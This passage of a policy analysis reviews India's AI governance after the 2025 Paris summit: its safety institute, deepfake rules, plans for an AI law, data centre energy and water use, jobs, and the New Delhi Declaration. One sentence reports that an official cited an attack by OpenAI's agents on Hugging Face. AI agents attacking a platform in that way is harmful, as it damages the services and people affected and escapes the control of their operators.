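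On the same day MeitY set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise the AIGEG. The TPEC supplies expertise while the AIGEG sets the direction, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Its members include Ravindran, the director of IIT Gandhinagar, and representatives of three industry bodies: Nasscom for software, MAIT for hardware and the Data Security Council of India. The drafters had also wanted people experienced in law and public policy, and in national security. The names in MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) suggest that industry is much better represented than either of these fields, and the list includes no one from civil society. MeitY's secretary chairs the TPEC and, as the AIGEG's convener, also helps run the body it advises.

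### A safety institute still looking for staff

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is harder to assess, because officials describe it differently. The November 2025 guidelines called it "recently established" and proposed that it test AI systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. Vaishnaw has called it "a virtual network of institutions", each working on a particular problem, such as deepfake detection at IIT Jodhpur.

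Recruitment notices suggest that the institute has had little central staff and no settled remit. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) invited applications until 2 June 2026 for someone to lead the institute, with duties that would include finalising its scope of work and recruiting a team. In September the Mission advertised for a manager to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", according to IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026).

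On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said the Safe and Trusted AI pillar had 13 projects and would add more after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). So nearly a year after the Guidelines described the institute as established, the government had yet to constitute it formally. A week earlier, the Hindustan Times had published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

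Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard test of how safely a model behaves. The complaint carries some weight because he works at the institution that Vaishnaw held up as an example. The government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has at least published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, although it did so before the institute had a director.

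### Risk framework and incident database

The guidelines called for a risk framework based on Indian evidence instead of one copied from abroad. To collect that evidence, they proposed a national database of AI incidents, where companies and individuals could report harm without fear of penalties. They scheduled preparations for the database in the short term and its operation in the medium term.

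In February 2026 PIB still listed both the framework and the reporting system as recommendations. The September advertisement for a manager also included developing risk assessment tools and frameworks, so that work appears unfinished.

Ministry sources were more relaxed about incidents in September, saying that companies already have to report them to the authorities, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They were probably referring to the 2022 rules that require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours. Those rules would cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's network, but not obviously a lending model that turns down women more often than men, or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The drafters wanted evidence of harms like the last two.

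Individual sectors have acted separately. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has drafted a common format for recording AI incidents in telecoms, and the telecom regulator issued draft guidelines on 30 October 2026. Neither draft is binding, but both fit the sector-by-sector approach better than anything the AIGEG has been set up to do.

### The binding rules on AI-generated content

India's clearest binding step on AI since Paris concerns deepfakes. In February 2026 the government amended its 2021 rules for online platforms, effective 20 February. The amended rules define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual content created or altered with a computer so that it appears real. The definition excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work.

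Platforms must detect and label such content and restrict harmful examples. If a court or competent authority flags an item, the platform must take it down within three hours, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

The government soon proposed stricter rules, in a draft that Nadkarni described in April. The February rules require a label to be "prominently visible", but the draft would require it to stay on screen throughout a video. Audio would need a clear disclosure at the start, and platforms would have to embed permanent data identifying the system that made the content. The stricter labels were still a proposal in early July.

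The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, called for the "unconditional withdrawal" of the draft amendments, which they saw as a threat to press freedom. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship".

The government defends the rules by pointing to the damage deepfakes do. Vaishnaw said in October that people believe them and "get lured into doing wrong things". That is a good reason to have rules, and the exemption for ordinary editing partly addresses the worry about their scope. The objection about power remains, because a platform with three hours to act has little time to check whether an order is lawful, and it risks trouble for keeping a post up but almost none for removing it. A moderator in a hurry may also struggle to tell satire of a politician from a fraudulent video of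 one.

The rules therefore help India fulfil its promise in the Statement to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", and as binding law, they go further than the Statement required. But they also put at risk its promise of an approach based on human rights, which include free expression.

Victims of deepfakes can also go to court. In April the Delhi High Court barred people from using AI to exploit the image and voice of the actor Allu Arjun, and the Bombay High Court said it would protect another actor, Kartik Aaryan, similarly. Both courts relied on existing law, as the Guidelines had envisaged. But most victims cannot afford to sue within days, as film stars can.

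### How the government changed its mind

In December 2025 the government still held the position set out in the Guidelines. *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025) reports that S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said India was unlikely to pass a standalone AI law at that stage and would use existing laws. Similarly, under its terms of reference from April 2026, the AIGEG is to study the need for "legal amendments", not for a new statute.

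The shift became public in the summer. In June Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that the information technology law predated the rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. On 3 July Krishnan went further, saying that "now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation." He said the ministry could prepare a draft but could not predict when a law would come out. Six days later, according to Nadkarni, he said that the government would start talking to interested groups and drafting.

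Events abroad seem to have added to the pressure. At the October conference where he discussed the safety institute, Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails. He also objected to the United States and China settling safety rules between themselves. Yet two weeks earlier, the ministry had said that India had no reason to slow its own AI push. These positions are compatible if India sees itself mainly as an AI user in need of protection from other countries' models.

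On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper would focus on safety, deepfakes and skills. He wanted a "techno-legal" solution, which in Indian policy means building legal requirements into the technology itself, for instance by having software check for consent before sharing someone's data. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, but the consultation was still due "in the coming weeks", according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

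The ministry did not publish the consultation paper within the month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on those developments. Publication would be an early step, with public comments, a bill and a vote in Parliament still to come.

### Voluntary rules or a statute

The delay is also a reasonable argument for the voluntary approach. If models change too fast for officials to finish a consultation paper, a detailed statute could be out of date before it takes effect. Voluntary codes are easier to revise, and the drafters hoped they would produce evidence of which safeguards work before regulators made any compulsory. They also spare small companies the cost of compliance. To encourage companies to join, the drafters suggested official certification, technical help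 and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal protection.

The weakness of voluntary guidelines is that only careful companies will sign up. The government has acknowledged much of this. In its February account of the Guidelines, PIB noted that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that it is unclear how liability divides between developers, deployers and users, and that people often have no accessible way to complain. A statute could deal with all three. It could also avoid most of the problem of law lagging behind technology by setting duties and rights in the act and leaving technical standards to regulators, who can update them more often.

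A statute could also bind the state, which voluntary codes for industry cannot do. The lack of a "human rights based" sutra matters most here, since human rights are first of all claims against governments. The Guidelines recommend training police to investigate AI-enabled crime and officials to use AI responsibly, but propose no specific limits on police use of AI. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm needs to know that a machine was involved, get reasons and be able to appeal to a person, all of which a law could guarantee.

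The main objections to such a law are about security and administration. Agencies would object to disclosing how they detect fraud or terrorism, and appeals take staff. Narrow exemptions could meet the security objection, and the staffing objection is weaker for a government that wants to use AI on hundreds of millions of people. The bigger risk is that India passes a law that gives officials more power to order removals, as the February rules did, but places no new duties on them. Vaishnaw's outline in October did little to rule this out, since he said industry would have to take the primary responsibility for AI's risks.

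## Energy, jobs and the New Delhi Declaration

The Paris signatories agreed mainly to gather information on energy and work, so India could meet its energy commitment without slowing data centre construction. It plans to expand data centre capacity about fivefold by 2030.

### What Paris set up on energy

The International Energy Agency (IEA) says its executive director, Fatih Birol, announced the energy observatory at the Paris summit. The agency launched it later in 2025. The observatory publishes data on data centres' electricity use by region, along with 20 examples of AI in use across the energy sector. One is a campus in Pune that uses AI to run its heating, ventilation and cooling more efficiently. That example shows AI saving energy in India, but not how much energy Indian data centres use. The IEA credited "a wide range of partners" with helping to develop the observatory but did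 not name them, so it is unclear whether India supplied any data.

The "Council for Sustainable AI" that Modi welcomed in Paris was probably the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France and two UN agencies launched on the same day with 91 partners. Ten governments backed it at the start, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). They included Britain, which had refused to sign the Statement, but not India, which had co-chaired the summit.

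India joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI later, and by June 2026 it was one of 14 governments listed on the coalition's *Members & Supporters* page. Joining commits India to very little, because the coalition describes itself as "not binding" and asks supporters only to endorse a shared vision.

### Small models and large data centres

India's own Governance Guidelines address the environment in their seventh sutra, on safety, resilience and sustainability. They call for resource-efficient AI and encourage "lightweight" models, which need less computing power for each answer. A clinic that uses AI only to transcribe patients' notes, for instance, has little need for a model with 105 billion parameters. The IndiaAI Mission, however, funds more large models than small ones. Even efficient models don't guarantee lower total consumption, since people may use AI more as it gets cheaper.

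Total consumption is set to rise quickly. The capacity figures below come from an official factsheet, reported in IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). The shares of national electricity come from Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, as reported in webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026). The other figures come from a December 2026 white paper by the Indian research institute TERI (The Energy and Resources Institute) and the pump maker Grundfos, as summarised in Das's *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030*.

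| | 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.57 gigawatts (GW) | Nearly 8 GW by 2030 |
| Share of India's electricity | About 0.5% | Up to 2% over the next decade |
| Electricity used in a year | – | 45 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 1.3 times what Indian Railways uses |
| Cooling water used in a year | 150 billion litres | 358 billion litres by 2030 |

India may not reach 8 GW by the end of 2030. It added 0.387 GW in 2025 and would need to add about 1.5 GW a year, nearly four times as much.

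Official estimates of data centres' power needs after 2030 vary widely. Earlier in 2026 the power ministry expected data centres to need 13.56 GW by 2031–32, according to *India's Data Centre Capacity Soars 4x to 1,500 MW, Fueling AI Boom*. In July the government told Parliament that AI data centres would add 26.3 GW by then, according to ANI's *AI Data Centres to Boost Power Demand by 26.3 GW* (2026). In August its estimate for all data centres was 17 GW. The July and August figures are inconsistent, since AI data centres alone cannot need more power than all data centres together. One figure may count expected demand and another requested grid connections.

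Karandikar's 2% estimate looks low next to these projections, though it fits the 8 GW one much better than the later ones. If 1.57 GW of capacity uses 0.5% of India's electricity today, 8 GW used in the same way would use about 2.5% of today's total, and 17 GW about 5.4%. India's electricity consumption would have to grow to 2.7 times its current level for 17 GW to use only 2%.

### Can clean power meet the demand?

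Mayank Tewari, a senior official in the renewable energy ministry, said India was well equipped to meet data centres' future energy needs, according to webindia123's *India's growing clean energy capacity can support data centre expansion* (2026). In its July reply, the government said that renewables would probably meet much of the new load, and that non-fossil sources already made up half of India's installed capacity, five years ahead of its 2030 target. It reported that renewable capacity had grown by more than 116 GW, compared with 21 GW of new coal, and planned to spend ₹9.16 lakh crore (₹9.16 trillion) on transmission.

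The quantities are plausible. Wind and solar farms produce perhaps a fifth to a quarter of their rated output, so 116 GW of capacity would supply roughly 23–29 GW on average. That would be enough for 17 GW of data centres, but homes, factories and electric vehicles will also need some of it.

Timing is a harder problem, because data centres run all night, when solar panels produce nothing, and coal still generates most of India's electricity, though it no longer dominates installed capacity. The government hopes nuclear power will help. A new law, the SHANTI Act, is meant to allow small reactors that could supply data centres, but these are still only planned. The government's other measures, such as open-access rules and green transmission corridors, promote renewable energy in general. Nothing in the August reply, as reported in Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth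 of data centres*, would oblige a data centre to buy clean power.

### Water

The water figures are less certain than the electricity ones. CEEW, an Indian energy and water think tank, gives the same 150 billion litres for 2024 instead of 2026 and credits the figure to a market-research firm, so it is probably an estimate and may be out of date. TERI projects that water use will grow 2.4 times while capacity grows more than fivefold, so it seems to assume that cooling will need much less water per unit of capacity.

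An unnamed senior government official called the fear that data centres will drain local water supplies "flawed", according to Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026). The official said that older sites cool by evaporating water, while new ones recirculate it and need almost no more from day to day. In Visakhapatnam, where Google and Microsoft have announced large sites, the official said operators would mostly use wastewater, treated sewage or desalinated seawater. But the official also said that the city's data centres would draw their whole industrial supply from river diversions, which seems to conflict with the claim that they would mostly use those other sources.

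Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity, and evaporative cooling does the reverse. Ritu Mathur of TERI warned that "a lower energy footprint does not automatically mean a lower water footprint". India has nearly 18% of the world's people and 4% of its fresh water, so saving water may well be worth the extra electricity in dry regions, though the added demand would make the clean-power target harder to reach.

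### Firm incentives and soft limits

India does have some binding rules. A minister told Parliament in August that an AI data centre proposed as a building project needs environmental clearance if it has more than 20,000 square metres of floor space (IANS, *AI Data Centres Need Green Nod*, 2026). As part of that process, officials check how much fresh water is available, especially in dry areas, and how the site will recycle the water it uses. State pollution boards enforce a 1974 water law and a 1981 air law, and separate rules cover groundwater.

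Almost all of this predates Paris, and little of it was written for data centres. The clearance system has no category for them and treats them as construction projects, according to The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres*. Floor space is a poor measure of their impact, because a small hall of AI chips can draw more power than a much larger one of ordinary servers.

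The Bureau of Indian Standards has published ways to measure data centres' energy use, water use and carbon emissions, which India Briefing's *Understanding India's BIS Framework for Data Centre Efficiency* (2026) describes as common metrics. One is power usage effectiveness, a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers. A site where all the electricity reached the computers would score 1. TERI estimates that cooling takes 30–40% of a site's electricity, which implies a score of at least 1.4 to 1.7. These metrics would let officials compare sites, but the August reply mentioned no duty to publish the scores and no cap on a site's electricity use.

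The incentives for data centres are firmer. Systemiq's *Scaling India’s Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the 2026 Budget announced a tax holiday until 2047, that data centres have the legal status of infrastructure, and that 15 states have used their own policies to attract them.

In October 2026 NITI Aayog advised states to look past investment announcements and check whether they have enough electricity, water and land for a data centre, according to Business Standard's *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres* (2026). It also wanted states to tie incentives to measurable results on skills, innovation and sustainable resource use, according to webindia123's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework* (2026). This is the most useful step India has taken on AI and the environment since Paris, because a state has the most leverage before it grants land and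 subsidies. But it is only advice, and states compete for these projects. Karnataka, at least, has promised a tighter check on power and water in its data centre policy for 2026–2031, according to Kava and Karunakaran's *Karnataka’s new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus*.

### Jobs and training

The signatories in Paris named no host, members or starting date for their network of job observatories, so India had no specific body to join. The nearest Indian equivalent is the AIGEG, which is meant to assess AI's effect on jobs and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

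The idea behind the sorting is sensible. A tool that reads X-rays in a district with no radiologist threatens few jobs and might go straight to "deploy". Software that could replace a whole call centre might belong under "pilot" or "defer" until its staff can find other work. But a "defer" label would probably not stop a private employer, since India has no AI law to enforce it. It would have more effect on the government's own purchases.

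The IndiaAI Mission's skills programme aims to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, mostly future AI specialists. This support would do little for a 45-year-old payroll clerk, who is closer to the kind of worker the Paris signatories had in mind when they wrote about working conditions and labour markets.

NITI Aayog has been more worried about jobs than Modi was in Paris. In October 2025 it warned that employment in India's technology services could fall from at least 7.5 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031, but said that with the right preparation India could gain up to 4 million new jobs instead. The range is so wide that the forecast is mainly a reason to collect better data, which was the purpose of the observatories.

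### What changed between Paris and New Delhi

India had its best chance to strengthen the Paris commitments in February 2026, when it hosted the next summit in the series. The participants adopted the New Delhi Declaration, which is also voluntary. The table compares the Paris Statement with the declaration's text as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

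| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | A focus on "open AI models" | Open-source applications can help, "where appropriate" | Weakened |
| Human rights | AI that is "human rights based" | No mention | Dropped |
| Safety | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; "industry-led voluntary measures" | Weakened |
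| Market concentration | "avoiding market concentration" | No mention, but a call for affordable access | Dropped |
| Energy | AI "sustainable for people and the planet"; an observatory | Energy-efficient AI; voluntary principles and a playbook | Partly kept |
| Work | Labour markets, working conditions and "social dialogue"; observatories | Skills, retraining and AI literacy; voluntary principles and a playbook | Narrowed |
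| Global governance | A UN dialogue and scientific panel | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" | Weakened |
| Science | One of three general principles | Shared research infrastructure; a network of institutions | Expanded |

The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety", "inclusive" or "sustainable", although the last two are in the Paris Statement's title. The omission of human rights is the most surprising change, because one of India's three themes for the summit, People, was about AI that "safeguards rights", according to a PIB background paper.

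In the New Delhi Declaration, participants acknowledged AI's "growing demands" on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. This was more candid than the Paris statement, in which signatories recorded only that they had discussed "issues related to AI and energy". But the New Delhi participants presented efficiency mainly as a way to make AI cheaper and more widely available, and did not mention the climate. The Declaration includes neither the efficiency benchmarks for data centres nor the green rules for government purchasing that *People, planet, progress*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, had suggested before the summit.

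The declaration also uses weaker verbs. The participants "take note" of most of the summit's new initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text.

### Wider support or a smaller request

Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations initially joined the Declaration. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February. The government magazine New India Samachar still gave the total as 91 in late March, in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The United States and the United Kingdom are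 on the list.

India can fairly say it broadened the coalition. The embassy's list includes 51 of the 58 countries on the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris list. It also includes up to 36 that had not signed in Paris, among them Russia, Iran and the two countries that had refused to sign. Poorer countries depend on the United States and China for chips and models, so having both on one text about access to AI has some value for them. But a few Paris signatories are missing, including Thailand, Uruguay and Nigeria, which was a founding member of the Public Interest AI Platform.

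The wording suggests that India got this support mainly by asking for less. American negotiators had reportedly disliked the Paris references to inclusivity, the environment and the UN, and the New Delhi text omits all three. That makes the American signature easier to explain, though it doesn't prove that Washington asked for the cuts. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because Britain had found the Paris text too vague on global governance and the New Delhi text contains even less on that subject. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

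India widened support for the part of the Paris agenda it cares about most: affordable access, skills and efficient technology. Few governments object to these. The parts that might have constrained a government or a large company mostly disappeared.

The voluntary initiatives could still make up for some of this if they produced something useful. They include a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects that other countries can copy, a shared library of safety tools and tests called the Trusted AI Commons, and playbooks on infrastructure and workforce training. The playbooks, at least, are finished, but they will have an effect only if someone follows them. The summit also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly. In the August reply to Parliament, six months after the summit, the minister cited its working group on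 resilience and efficiency as a body set up "to examine" energy and water use, but reported no findings from it.
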